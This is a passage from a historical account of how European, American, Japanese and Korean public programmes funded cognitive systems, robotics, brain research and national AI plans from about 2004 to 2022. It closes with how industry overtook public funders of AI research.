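CoSy ran from September 2004 to August 2008. Its researchers started from the view that most existing machines had "insect-like" intelligence, as Christensen, Kruijff and Wyatt (2010) put it in the project's book, *Cognitive Systems*. Such machines could not explain what they were doing or improve by taking advice. The researchers blamed this partly on fragmentation in their field, where separate groups worked on vision, language and planning, and few tried to combine the results.

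They therefore brought these specialists into one project with seven partners, none of them a robot manufacturer. The Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm coordinated it and worked on maps and navigation. Birmingham contributed many of the ideas about architecture, Freiburg worked on planning, and the German AI research centre in Saarbrücken worked on dialogue. Darmstadt and Ljubljana worked on recognising object categories, and a psychology group in Paris studied how perception depends on movement.

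The researchers illustrated their goal with an imaginary household robot called Fido. Its owners show it round the house and later ask it to clear the table. It removes the plates and cutlery but moves the glasses to one side. When an owner asks why, Fido replies that its movements can be clumsy, so it will load the glasses after everything that might break them. It does not recognise a vase on the table, so it asks what to do. To do all this, Fido needs to see, plan and talk, and to know something about its own limits.

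The researchers used CogAff, a grid of nine boxes from Birmingham, to work out which components such a robot needs. The columns are perception, central processing and action. The rows are reactive processes, which control skilled behaviour as it happens; deliberative processes, which consider, before the robot acts, what might happen; and "meta-management", which monitors the robot's own thinking. A robot does not need a component in every box.

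Suppose someone tells a robot to put the mug beside the box, and there are two mugs on the table. The instruction doesn't specify which mug, so the language component needs information from vision, such as which one the speaker is pointing at. The planner then determines that the robot has to move a plate first. It uses a few categories, such as "beside" and "on top of", because planning several steps ahead in exact coordinates would be very difficult. A reactive process controls the arm, which does require continuous measurements. If the gripper repeatedly slips off the handle, meta-management should detect the repetition and stop it.

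The components have to run at the same time, and they represent the world differently. Vision, for instance, deals with edges and patches of movement, and language with words and their meanings. The team found that most available software toolkits either committed the user to one architecture or suited large numbers of simple programs, so they wrote their own, CAST, which let them connect components quickly and try different arrangements. ICT Results credits this open-source toolkit with several spin-off initiatives.

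The project built two robots. The Explorer mapped a building's walls, distances and types of room. If it detected a coffee machine, it might classify the room as a kitchen, and it could talk with a person about its surroundings. The PlayMate was an arm that used vision to find objects on a table and moved them in response to spoken or written instructions. The project aimed to combine abilities that researchers had usually studied separately. Both robots did this, but neither came close to matching Fido's abilities.

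Parts of the original plan also shrank. *Cognitive Systems for Cognitive Assistants*, Christensen's slides introducing the project, set milestones for months 18, 36 and 48, the last of them on social interaction and long-term adaptation. The introduction to the 2010 book lists only the first two. The book has system chapters on the Explorer and the PlayMate but not on the Philosopher, the scenario about a robot that reflects on its own actions, although it includes a long essay on philosophical robotics. Heinrich Bülthoff, one of the project's scientific advisers, wrote in his endorsement of the book that the Commission's objective was still a long way off.

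This criticism is weaker than it would be of a product, because Christensen had said from the start that the objective was science rather than engineering systems. But the project's main scientific claim, that progress depends on putting the parts together, is hard to test with two robots that had different bodies and jobs.

Other FP6 teams took different approaches. COSPAL, which had a partner at Linköping University in Sweden, used neural networks to process what a robot saw and added a supervising layer of rule-based AI. Its robot could take on increasingly complex tasks without extra programming. RobotCub built iCub, a robot the size of a three-year-old, because its designers thought a machine would learn best from its own experience, beginning with reaching and grasping. A robot in the MACS project picked out an object by what it could be used for, placed it on a pressure switch to open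 a door, and went through.

Several of these teams continued their work under FP7. COSPAL's partners started DIPLECS to test their design in a car, as an artificial co-pilot that would watch the road and traffic. Jeremy Wyatt, who had worked on CoSy at Birmingham, coordinated a project with five other partners on a robot that could find and fill gaps in its own knowledge. CORDIS gives Birmingham's share as €1.82 million. The project addressed the self-knowledge that Fido needed and CoSy had only partly supplied.

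### The EUCog networks and the aims of the field

The researchers had their own forums for discussing the field's direction. FP6 funded euCognition, a network that organised workshops, courses and staff exchanges and, according to CORDIS, helped newcomers from companies and research institutes join the field. FP7 funded its successor, EUCogII, which had several hundred members and planned about 30 events.

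The CORDIS description of EUCogII refers to "fragmentation and the lack of a clear agenda" in research on artificial cognitive systems. CoSy's 2003 proposal described much the same problem, and ECVision had set out to write a roadmap even earlier. This suggests that the Commission's money had enlarged the field faster than it had united it, although applicants for a grant to bring researchers together have a reason to stress fragmentation.

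Part of the disagreement was about what cognition is. Vernon, Metta and Sandini (2007) divided the field into "cognitivist" approaches, which treat thinking as manipulating symbols, "emergent" ones, such as neural networks, and hybrids of the two. The logic programs of the Fifth Generation project were cognitivist. On the cognitivist view, engineers can write much of a machine's knowledge in advance, and the machine may not need a body. On many emergent accounts, a system has to develop its abilities by acting in the world, which makes a childlike robot such as iCub a sensible investment. These differences made it hard to agree on a common test for the whole field, although one of EUCogII's main jobs was to set challenges that would measure progress.

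People also disagreed about whether the research should aim to be useful. In April 2006 euCognition paid for a symposium in Bristol on a British "grand challenge" to understand the architecture of brain and mind. According to the University of Stirling guide, the challenge aimed only to advance science, whereas euCognition's roadmap explicitly aimed to contribute to applications too. Stork tried to accommodate both aims. He wrote that such research is open-ended and has no "final" results, but that the Commission still expected it to help engineers build safer and more reliable systems.

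These plans included little about whether anyone should limit the research. EUCogII's four areas of work were the state of the art, future challenges, education and outreach. Stork, an official whose job was to fund such research, touched on the question in his 2012 talk, after more than an hour on robots, learning and machines that understand. He closed with two short epilogues under the heading "(Ethical?)". One was the German folk tale of the fisherman and his wife, who lose everything because she keeps wishing for more. It reads like a mild warning about ambition. The outline of the talk does not include a proposal for a rule after it.

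The lack of interest in a limit is understandable. CoSy's researchers thought human-like performance would remain out of reach for many years, and they had little reason to worry about succeeding, given how little their robots could do. Anyone who wanted a limit would also have had to persuade the officials and national representatives who wrote and approved the work programme, and their stated aim was to make Europe a leader in the technology.

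### The move to robotics in Horizon 2020

Towards the end of FP7, the programme changed direction out of a desire for more practical results, and the changing name of the Commission's office reflects this. CoSy's coordinator knew it as the Cognition Unit. It was called "Cognitive Systems, Interaction, Robotics" when Stork, who worked there, wrote about the 2011–12 work programme, and "Robotics" by 2013, when Král was its head.

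The Commission had been moving this way for some time. Stork counted 75 FP7 grants signed or nearly signed, and wanted more robotics companies, most of them small or medium-sized, to take part. He pointed to ECHORD, a project that brought manufacturers and academics together, and to euRobotics, an open forum run jointly with the EUROP platform. In the 2012 talk on FP7's future, the Commission's speaker presented "increasing impact" as a feature of Horizon 2020, the next Framework Programme, and outlined a possible scheme for robotics.

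Král described the plan in more detail the following year. Horizon 2020 would try to get many more industrial and service robots into use and bring the technology closer to market, partly through trials in real applications. Vision systems would have to become cheaper and more reliable. He also expected work for vision researchers in digital content, where very large collections of data needed new methods of analysis.

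This would have been harder for a project like CoSy to satisfy, because it had no manufacturer among its partners and much of what it promised was theory. Researchers on navigation, grasping or human–robot dialogue could present the same work as a step towards a usable robot. The work of those who mainly wanted to understand cognition fitted less well, though the Commission was also planning very large "flagship" projects, one of which became the Human Brain Project.

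Král called the work on image understanding in FP7 "highly productive", but he was responsible for part of it and did not compare it with what the same money might have achieved elsewhere. The programme was hard to judge more strictly because it was open-ended. Critics could judge the Fifth Generation project by its target for inferences per second and by its machines' failure to sell. But the Commission had asked for progress towards a distant goal, in scenarios that applicants chose, so almost any competent project could show some progress.

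Officials weakened the position of the older kind of research without having to forbid it. They changed what they asked for, and many researchers adjusted their proposals. Researchers also kept meeting. The *Proceedings of EUCognition 2016*, on "cognitive robot architectures", include papers on service robots, spatial cognition and robots that recognise themselves in a mirror, as well as one by David Vernon on two ways not to design a cognitive architecture.

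## DARPA's cognitive computing programme and the robot programmes of Japan and Korea, 1998 to 2013

### Why DARPA returned to machines that reason

DARPA resumed work on reasoning machines in 2002, while the European Commission was still funding its first small projects in cognitive vision. The agency's Information Processing Technology Office (IPTO) ran the work. Brachman and Lemnios saw themselves as reviving an earlier office with the same initials, which lasted from 1962 to 1985 and did much to establish computer science as a field. Its first head, J. C. R. Licklider, had imagined people and computers working in close partnership.

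The growing complexity of computer systems also gave DARPA a practical motive. Most of a system's lifetime cost now came after production, and its operators needed more and more training. These problems explain why DARPA wanted a different kind of system, but not why reasoning machines should work this time, when Strategic Computing's contractors had struggled to meet their main milestones.

The two men had three reasons for optimism. They expected computers to soon match the processing capacity of animal brains, and perhaps human ones. Brain research in the 1990s had produced new models of how people think. AI programs had also started doing practical work, such as controlling spacecraft and finding patterns in large databases. They conceded that none of these reasons was decisive alone. The third was probably the strongest, because a computer with the capacity of a brain still needs a program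 that makes it think.

Their long-term plan began with software that knew something about its own workings and could help a programmer debug it. The next steps were networks that understood their own purpose, then agents that could perceive their surroundings and explain their reasoning. DARPA's first big programme went straight to the assistant, which would need some of each of these abilities.

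### What CALO and RADAR had to learn

In July 2003 DARPA (2003) announced the first contracts for the Perceptive Assistant that Learns (PAL), later renamed the Personalized Assistant that Learns. SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, received $22 million for the first phase of a five-year contract and shared the work with 20 other institutions, including Boeing, MIT and Stanford. Carnegie Mellon University received $7 million.

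Carnegie Mellon designed RADAR, an assistant for busy managers, to organise email, plan meetings, allocate scarce office space, maintain a website and help with quarterly reports. SRI's assistant, CALO, had the broader job of handling the routine parts of many connected decisions and helping when something unexpected happened. Both systems had to learn from the people who used them.

DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005), part of the agency's budget request to Congress, includes a rule that an assistant should ask when its confidence falls below a threshold. Suppose two officers want the same hour in a commander's diary. The commander has answered one of them within minutes and left the other waiting for days, so the assistant infers that the first matters more. It then estimates how likely this inference is to be right. If the estimate is high enough, it books the meeting.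 Otherwise it asks and learns from the answer.

The commander could also give advice, either as a general policy, such as keeping Fridays free for inspections, or as a specific instruction. The software had to turn each sentence of advice into something a scheduling program could carry out. This is difficult because the program also needs a rule for whether an urgent call from headquarters overrides the inspections.

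According to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2008), by the end of fiscal 2007 the PAL prototype could learn its user's interests, priorities and role in the organisation. It used this knowledge to rank email and files by importance and to prepare briefings. A planning component could recognise which task the user was doing, then make suggestions, do the task itself, or delegate it to somebody and monitor progress.

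DARPA had promised experiments every year. Carnegie Mellon's evaluators asked outside volunteers to reorganise a disrupted conference, using an inbox full of messages about it. One group used ordinary office software, another used RADAR with its learning switched off, and a third used the complete system. Including the second group allowed the evaluators to separate the effect of learning from that of the interface. The group with the complete system did best, so the learning helped, at least with this kind of office task. SRI also compared a copy of CALO that had learned from its users with one that had not.

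DARPA's reports to Congress contain fewer measurements than this. In a related programme, Integrated Learning, software had to learn to plan air operations or medical evacuations after watching an expert do it once. DARPA tested the software against novices in 2007 and experts in 2009 and 2010, but its accounts of these contests leave out who won.

Another programme, Bootstrapped Learning, taught software through graded lessons, like a school curriculum. For 2010 the agency planned to test it on a subject unknown to its developers, which would directly test the office's original aim of coping with surprise. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) gave the goal as establishing "incontrovertible system generality". DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) reported success but did not use the word "incontrovertible".

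PAL made much less progress on self-knowledge. In 2005 DARPA planned to make the assistant examine its own behaviour and learn from the experience, which is close to the reflection that Brachman and Lemnios had asked for. The budget documents of 2006, 2007 and 2008 still listed this as future work. By 2010 the agency had reduced the goal to a system that could model its own behaviour. In February 2011 that was still only planned, for what turned out to be PAL's last year in this budget. DARPA put about $226 million into PAL from fiscal 2005 to 2011, including estimates for two of the years.

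### Why the brain-inspired programme stopped early

In a smaller programme, Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), DARPA used the human mind as a model. A cognitive architecture is the overall plan of a mind, including its types of memory, what directs its attention and how perception influences its decisions. The agency wanted designs that combined findings from neuroscience and psychology with the symbols and rules of older AI.

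According to Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?*, eight teams produced blueprints in the first phase. The University of Maryland's computer scientists wanted an agent with many of a child's abilities and little initial knowledge. They kept its environment simple so they could concentrate on making its parts work together. The European designers of iCub also used a child as their model, but they built a physical robot.

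The programme also produced a "cognitive decathlon", a set of tests for separate skills such as visual perception and memory. In 2005 DARPA planned to use it, with a second set of more complex problems, to compare brain-inspired systems with traditional AI. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2007) lists the decathlon among the results, but not the second set or the comparison.

That document, from February 2007, lists only completed tasks for BICA but many future tasks for the neighbouring programmes. Later that year, Route Fifty still reported that a second phase was under way and that DARPA was looking for teams to build and test the designs. DARPA had probably already dropped that plan or was about to.

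DARPA gave no reason in its budget documents, and lack of money is a poor explanation. Congress cut funding for cognitive computing for 2007, but BICA's group of learning programmes kept its planned $33.1 million, and DARPA expected the group to grow to $46.5 million by 2009. A likelier reason is that the surviving programmes promised something officers could use fairly soon. The Air Force was an obvious customer for software that plans air operations, but it is much harder to say who in the armed forces would have wanted a machine with the abilities of a child.

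### Who cut the budget

American defence budgets divide research into numbered programme elements. DARPA had funded cognitive computing from a broader element, but from fiscal 2005 (the year ending in September 2005) it gave the field its own, PE 0602304E, as Congress wanted. The separate element probably made cognitive computing easier to single out for cuts.

The table compares DARPA's plan of February 2005 with the latest figure in its later budget documents.

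| Fiscal year | Planned in 2005, $ million | Later figure, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 149.8 | 145.8 |
| 2006 | 200.8 | 159.2 |
| 2007 | 241.0 | 165.4 |
| 2008 | 263.4 | 174.7 (estimate) |
| 2009 | 274.2 | 122.8 |
| 2010 | 301.2 | 132.6 |
| 2011 | 309.2 | 81.8 |
| 2012 | – | 49.4 (estimate) |
| 2013 | – | 27.5 |
| 2014 | – | 15.8 |

The later figures total about $1.08 billion over ten years. Before adjusting for inflation, that is slightly more than DARPA had committed to Strategic Computing.

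Congress made the first large cuts. It took $37.4 million from the request for 2006, and $35 million of this came from the central project, which included PAL and BICA, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2006). In the summer of 2006, the House approved all of DARPA's $3.3 billion request for 2007 and added some money, while the Senate proposed to cut nearly $71 million from cognitive computing alone, according to *Senate vs Darpa* (2006). The final reduction for 2007 was $41.2 million. The assistants' share of that year's plan fell by exactly $30 million, although DARPA later restored about $6 million.

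Congress also took back $10 million from a project to design new processors for cognitive software. The idea was similar to the one behind Japan's inference machines. DARPA argued that existing computers suited arithmetic, so symbolic reasoning needed its own hardware, at least a hundred times faster than current systems. Its contractors achieved that improvement in early simulations, but by February 2007 DARPA had decided to stop funding the project after that year.

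DARPA also lowered its later plans in response to these cuts, so they had a longer effect than their size suggests. It reduced its plan for fiscal 2009 every year, from $274.2 million in 2005 to $145.3 million in 2008. Some of that reduction was a transfer of the more mature parts of PAL to a different budget for use in command systems. In 2009 the programme lost another $11 million when the government moved money to develop an H1N1 influenza vaccine.

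The executive branch was responsible for the steep fall in funding from $132.6 million in 2010 to the $49.4 million requested for 2012. A year earlier, the president's budget had included $88.5 million for 2012. The new request was $39.1 million lower, and DARPA listed none of the difference as a congressional cut. It attributed the reduction to the transfer of robotics work, the completion of PAL and a departmental drive to save on contractors and studies. Congress seems to have accepted the decision, because DARPA's budget justification of 2012 still lists $49.4 million for that year.

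The individual programmes account for the $83.3 million difference between 2010 and the 2012 request as follows.

| Where the money had gone in 2010 | Reduction, $ million |
|---|---|
| Software that reads text or understands video, moved to another line | 22.4 |
| PAL | 17.4 |
| Other learning and brain-inspired programmes | 26.4 |
| Decision tools and communications for military teams | 10.3 |
| Robot arms and hands | 4.8 |
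| Research on making butanol fuel, added by Congress | 2.0 |

More than a quarter of the fall therefore came from moving work to a different budget heading. DARPA requested $23.9 million for machine reading under its new line in 2011, slightly more than it had received in 2010. The butanol research had nothing to do with cognition, so budget headings do not always describe the work they fund.

The rest of the programme wound down over three years. In 2013 DARPA planned no money for the central project after 2014 (DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2013)). The whole line had only $27.5 million in 2013, according to its 2014 budget justification, and spent its last $15.8 million in fiscal 2014, according to the 2015 edition. As with the Commission's turn to robotics, this happened without anyone having to forbid the research.

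### What outlived DARPA's money

Siri is the best-known product to come out of PAL. DARPA credits the programme with advances in voice-based interaction that led to the launch of Siri Inc. in 2007, while PAL was still running. SRI set up the company, and one of its founders, Adam Cheyer, had worked on CALO. Apple bought the company in 2010 and built the assistant into the iPhone in October 2011, just after PAL's last year in the cognitive computing budget.

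The link between DARPA and Siri through SRI is solid, although DARPA has an interest in claiming such a popular product. Apple bought only the part of the original idea that customers could use at once. Siri answered spoken requests and could book a restaurant table, but CALO's designers had wanted an assistant that would work with one person for years and learn how that person made decisions.

Elements of PAL went into the Army's Command Post of the Future, which combines information from different sources in one display. DARPA had hoped for a bigger change. At the time, a command centre needed hundreds of people to support a few decision-makers, and DARPA's *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, a web page from about 2009, suggested that cognitive assistants could eliminate the need for such large staffs. DARPA later credited the Army's system with more timely decisions and better-coordinated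 operations but gave no figure for staff saved.

DARPA also returned to brain-inspired research after BICA, but its aim changed from designing a whole mind to building efficient hardware. By 2010 a DARPA project called Biomimetic Computing had simulated a million brain cells and connected them to a robot modelled on an ape. The project cost $5.3 million that year. IBM and its partners won $4.9 million for the first phase of SyNAPSE, a programme to build electronics that would work like neurons and use as little power as a brain, according to Nanowerk's *IBM gets DARPA funding for building revolutionary computer modeled after the brain*. In September 2013 the agency was again collecting ideas for computers inspired by the brain's cortex, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *DARPA seeks human brain-like computers for complex signal processing and data analysis*.

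Such a grant was small for IBM. Its research division also built Watson, a question-answering system that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. The company then began selling "cognitive computing" under the Watson name. By then DARPA, the most important public sponsor of cognitive computing, was giving up work under that label.

### Humanoid robots and short grants in Japan

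In Japan, Honda was ahead of the government in developing walking robots. The company had started work on them in 1986, and in 1996 it showed P2, an adult-sized robot that could walk and climb stairs without a cable. In 1998 MITI, the ministry behind the Fifth Generation project, started the Humanoid Robotics Project, a five-year programme to find useful work for such robots. Honda supplied the first ones, so the other teams could start with a robot that already walked.

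In the project's later years, its robots were tried out on practical jobs. They inspected industrial plant, sat in a digger and drove it, and helped a person carry a panel. Kawada Industries and a national research institute built a new model, HRP-2, which could lie down on the floor and get up again. This ability was important because the robot would eventually fall over.

The ministry could have cancelled its project without stopping Honda, which had already paid for more than a decade of research when the project began. Honda unveiled its ASIMO robot in 2000. But these robots' movement was more advanced than their intelligence. Watari (2004), in *Research Trends toward Intelligent Computing*, called robot brains "still immature" and looked to AI research for a breakthrough.

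Most of the public funding in Watari's survey of Japanese cognitive science and AI went to basic research on the brain. One project, from 1997 to 2003, tried to build brain-like devices and explain the brain's higher functions. Another, due to run from 2002 to 2006, studied how communication emerges between interacting people or machines. When such projects ended, their teams usually dissolved, and very few formed a new organisation to continue the work. The members presumably kept their university posts, but the results were scattered.

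Watari wrote that in the United States, joint work with industry began when a project ended. This was true of Siri but not of BICA. He also noted that DARPA demanded specific targets and demonstrations even in basic research, which probably helped companies see what they could use. Japan's response from 2002 was a programme of university centres, six of them in cognitive science, that would train researchers and might outlast individual grants. Watari also wanted an institute for cognitive science and AI, with staff working on everything from theory to applications.

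Part of his case was that statistical methods had limited potential, because nobody could collect data on every possible change in a machine's surroundings. Most funders of cognitive systems at the time would have agreed. Later systems trained on far more data than anyone had in 2004 went well beyond the limits he expected.

### South Korea's robots and its robot law

In 2003 South Korea's government listed robots among the technologies it expected to drive economic growth. Intelligent robots also became one of the long projects in its 21st Century Frontier research programme. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology led the work. The institute's best-known robot abroad was EngKey, which helped to teach English in primary schools in Daegu in 2010. Teachers in the Philippines spoke to the children through EngKey, so the robot did not have to hold a conversation itself.

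In 2004 Korea's information ministry proposed a "ubiquitous robotic companion", which was meant to make robots cheap by moving most of their computing to a central computer. A household robot would send sound and pictures over the country's fast broadband network, and the central computer would recognise the speech or the object, decide what to do and send instructions back. The robot would need little more than sensors, motors and a connection, and engineers could improve every robot at once by updating the central software. Whoever ran the central computer could also have switched off most of the robots' abilities at once, which was not possible with Honda's robots because they carried their own computers.

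In 2008 South Korea passed a law to promote the development and distribution of intelligent robots. The law defines them as machines that perceive their surroundings, judge the situation for themselves and move on their own, which comes close to what the Commission and DARPA meant by a cognitive system. It requires the government to draw up a plan for the industry every five years. It also provides for a charter of robot ethics to guide the robots' makers and users, but it sets no limit on how capable a robot may become.

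## Brain projects, national AI plans and the rise of company research, 2013 to 2022

### Three public brain projects

In 2013 and 2014 the European Union, the United States and Japan each started a very large programme of brain research. DARPA's brain-inspired programme of the mid-2000s had tried to design artificial minds from what scientists already knew about the brain. The planners of the new programmes thought scientists knew too little, and they spent most of their money on maps, instruments and software for neuroscience. Better AI was the main aim of one American project and a secondary aim in Europe.

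In 2013 the Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two "flagships"; the other studied graphene. The project began that October and grew partly out of Blue Brain, a Swiss project in which Henry Markram's team simulated small pieces of rodent brain on a supercomputer. According to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the applicants promised shared computing facilities for neuroscientists in the original grant proposal and hoped "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain".

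In a simulation of this kind, researchers write equations for how each type of neuron responds to incoming signals. They connect many copies of these model neurons in roughly the pattern seen in real tissue, and a computer then calculates the activity of the whole network in small time steps. The equations must include the strengths of the connections, which nobody had measured for most of the brain.

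President Barack Obama announced the US BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, with about $100 million for its first year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency and the initiative's main funder, paid for better ways to record and map brain circuits, but the initiative did not promise to simulate a brain.

The American project closest to AI was MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started it to find the rules by which the brain computes and use them in machine learning. The New York Times (2025) describes it as a $100 million effort that began in 2016. The scientists showed a mouse video clips while recording 76,000 cells in the part of its brain that handles vision. They then removed a cubic millimetre of that tissue, imaged it, traced the wiring and matched the recordings to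 the resulting map. Researchers can now see which cells connect and what each was doing when the mouse saw a particular scene.

Japan's science ministry launched Brain/MINDS in 2014. Its researchers mapped the brain of the marmoset, a small monkey whose brain resembles a human's more closely than a mouse's does, and used the animals to study brain diseases. The project had less to do with AI than the other two brain projects.

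| | Human Brain Project | BRAIN Initiative (NIH's part) | Brain/MINDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned money | €1 billion over ten years | $4.5 billion over twelve years | about ¥40 billion over ten years |
| Money provided | €607 million | about $3 billion by fiscal 2022 | about ¥3 billion in the first year |
| Main results | Brain atlas, simulation tools, brain-like computers | Recording tools, cell atlases, wiring maps | Marmoset atlases and disease models |

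The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* describes the €607 million as including partners' contributions, and Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* puts the EU's part at €406 million. Pipa and colleagues, however, call the whole amount EU funding. The original plan had relied on partners for about half of the planned €1 billion, so most of the shortfall was in their contributions.

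Nobody emulated a human brain. Pipa and colleagues, a panel of outside experts writing for the Commission, acknowledge that scientists still do not fully understand the brain, and that simulating it cell by cell needs more computing power than most researchers can get. They praise an atlas with more than 200 maps of brain areas, and a model of individual patients' brains that doctors were testing in a trial for epilepsy surgery. The most concrete products for AI were SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, two computers whose circuits imitate networks of neurons to use less energy. The panel is generous throughout, and gives more attention to publication and patent counts than to what else the money could have bought.

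The MICrONS results appeared in ten papers in April 2025, after more than seven years of work by over 150 scientists, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. The map covers 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. In the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*, the programme's head writes that the answer to IARPA's question of whether AI can improve by learning how the brain learns is now "closer to 'yes'". He expects the map to inform AI models but gives no example of a model it has improved. Meanwhile, AI had advanced enormously through neural networks, which had taken ideas from neuroscience decades earlier.

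### How protesters changed the Human Brain Project

The European project ran into trouble within months. Its three-member executive committee planned to cut most of its experimental and cognitive neuroscience, and many researchers thought the project would then build computing tools without enough science to put into them. On 7 July 2014 a group of neuroscientists attacked the project's science and management in an open letter to the Commission. The letter quickly gathered more than 800 signatures, Scientific American reported, and the signatories threatened a boycott.

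The critics' timing was good because the Commission was already reviewing the directors' plan for the second, much larger phase. In September the project's board began a mediation process with a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. All but two members sided with the critics on almost every point.

Without waiting for the committee's report, the board voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). Control passed to the 22-member governing board, as Science|Business reported in *Europe's €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*. In March the board restored cognitive neuroscience to the core of the project (Genethique, *Human Brain Project*, 2015).

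The mediators had also asked for fewer activities, a clearer public account of the project's purpose, and concrete aims achievable in the time left. They wanted part of the budget to go to open calls, so that outsiders could compete for it. Revising the plans took longer than changing the management. Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015) reported in September that the new board had still not presented its revised goals.

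The later project looked different in that it organised work around joint teams of scientists and engineers and combined simulation from single cells upwards with research that started from behaviour. It also merged its six computing platforms into one service, EBRAINS, to which the Commission gave another €38 million in 2024. Publications rose from 370 in the first two and a half years to 1,209 in the last three and a half, although any large project publishes more once it has results.

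A causal claim is easier to defend here than in any other case from this period, because the executive committee had been moving the other way and the board reversed it on the points the critics raised. The Commission's own review probably added pressure, so the letter may not have been enough by itself.

The protesters had leverage because the project needed them. A programme meant to unite European neuroscience would have looked absurd if several hundred neuroscientists had refused to take part. Some protesters also stood to gain from the open calls. They asked the Commission to spend the money differently and had no wish to halt the programme. The protest changed the programme's direction, and the Commission went on funding it for eight more years.

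### The national AI plans

In 2013 South Korea's science ministry launched Exobrain, a system for answering questions in Korean. The plan was to spend about ₩107 billion over ten years, part of it from companies. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government laboratory, led the work. Like IBM's Watson, Exobrain analysed a question, searched a large body of text for possible answers and scored them. In November 2016 it beat four human champions in a television quiz.

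In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, defeated the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul by four games to one. Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye's government promised ₩1 trillion (about $860 million) for AI over five years and said it hoped companies would add ₩2.5 trillion. Seven Korean companies agreed to put ₩3 billion each into a new research institute. The ministry had already planned such an institute, so the match explains the timing of the announcement better than the policy itself. Still, a company's research in London had led the Korean government to spend more, much as the Fifth Generation announcement had led the Americans and the British to do.

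Japan split its effort between two ministries. The economy ministry, successor to MITI, set up an AI research centre in 2015 at AIST, its national institute for industrial technology. In 2016 the science ministry set up the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) at RIKEN, the country's largest public research institute. AIP worked mostly on machine learning theory, including how a program can learn from few or badly labelled examples, and on uses in medicine and science. A council set up on Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's instructions was supposed to coordinate the ministries. The largest single sum, ¥19.5 billion in a supplementary budget, paid for facilities, including an AI supercomputer that outside researchers and companies could use.

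In September 2018 DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years. That figure included existing programmes, so the new money was less than the total. DARPA wanted systems that could explain themselves, adapt to new situations and use common sense. One programme, Machine Common Sense, aimed to match an 18-month-old child's knowledge of objects and people. DARPA had dropped a similar goal, along with its BICA programme, a decade earlier.

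The Commission announced its own plan in April 2018. It raised its AI spending under Horizon 2020 to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020 and hoped that public and private investment together would reach €20 billion by the end of 2020. In December it agreed a coordinated plan with the member states, which promised to write national strategies. The Commission controlled only its own spending and depended for the rest on national governments and companies, which had no obligation to contribute.

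| Plan | Who set the sum | Public money announced |
|---|---|---|
| Exobrain, 2013 | Korean science ministry | Most of ₩107 billion over ten years |
| Korean AI pledge, 2016 | President and science ministry | ₩1 trillion over five years |
| AIST facilities, 2016 | Japanese economy ministry and parliament | ¥19.5 billion |
| Science ministry's AI project, including RIKEN AIP, 2016 | Japanese science ministry and parliament | About ¥5.4 billion in the first year |
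| AI Next, 2018 | DARPA, subject to Congress | Over $2 billion over several years |
| EU plan, 2018 | European Commission | €1.5 billion over three years |

### How companies overtook the public funders

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019 alone. DARPA had promised little more than that for AI Next over several years.

The best-known measurement of this shift is a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which MIT Sloan summarises as showing that academics are being priced out. The three researchers combined records of where new PhDs took jobs, who wrote conference papers and who built the largest models. They also tracked who held the best score, and for how long, on 20 standard tests of tasks such as recognising images and translating text.

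| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who joined companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Ten largest AI models that came from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time that companies, alone or with universities, held the best test score | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

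Companies took over almost all of the most expensive work. They gained least in conference papers, most of which still had no company author in 2020. A good paper may need only a few researchers and a modest computer.

In 2021, the average image-recognition model from industry had 29 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the average academic one. The three researchers used parameters as a stand-in for compute. This is reasonable but rough, because a small model trained for longer can use more compute than a large one. Canada's public computing service could meet only a fifth of the demand for AI chips in recent years, after requests grew to 25 times their 2013 level. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) attributes almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs to industry.

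The same article puts industry's worldwide spending on AI in 2021 at more than $340 billion. American civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion, and the Commission planned to spend €1 billion. The comparison is uneven because it sets companies worldwide against only two public funders, leaves out defence and probably counts a good deal of ordinary business investment. But even if only 5 per cent of the company money went to research, that would be about $17 billion, six times the two funders' combined total.

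OpenAI changed its legal form because of these costs. It began in 2015 as a non-profit that did not want to have to make money. In 2019 it created a capped-profit company so that it could raise more money for computers and staff.

Later counts suggest that companies have kept their lead. Stanford University's AI Index attributes nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from about 60 per cent in 2023. Notable models are a wider category than the largest models, so these figures do not show that the companies' share fell after 2021 and then recovered. Company spending has grown far beyond its 2021 level.

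These figures show a correlation. Companies' money, computers and test results rose together. The money very plausibly led to the results, but the successes also attracted money. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* also lists data and skilled staff as advantages, and those are hard to separate from spending.

Whether a government could stop the research by withdrawing its grants depends less on the order of cause and effect than on how much of the research it funded. In 1973 the SRC could nearly close down a field in Britain. A public funder that stopped paying for AI in 2021 would have hurt universities badly but left almost all of the largest models unaffected. Companies would have felt the effect only after some years, through the supply of university-trained people they hire, and they could have paid for the training themselves.

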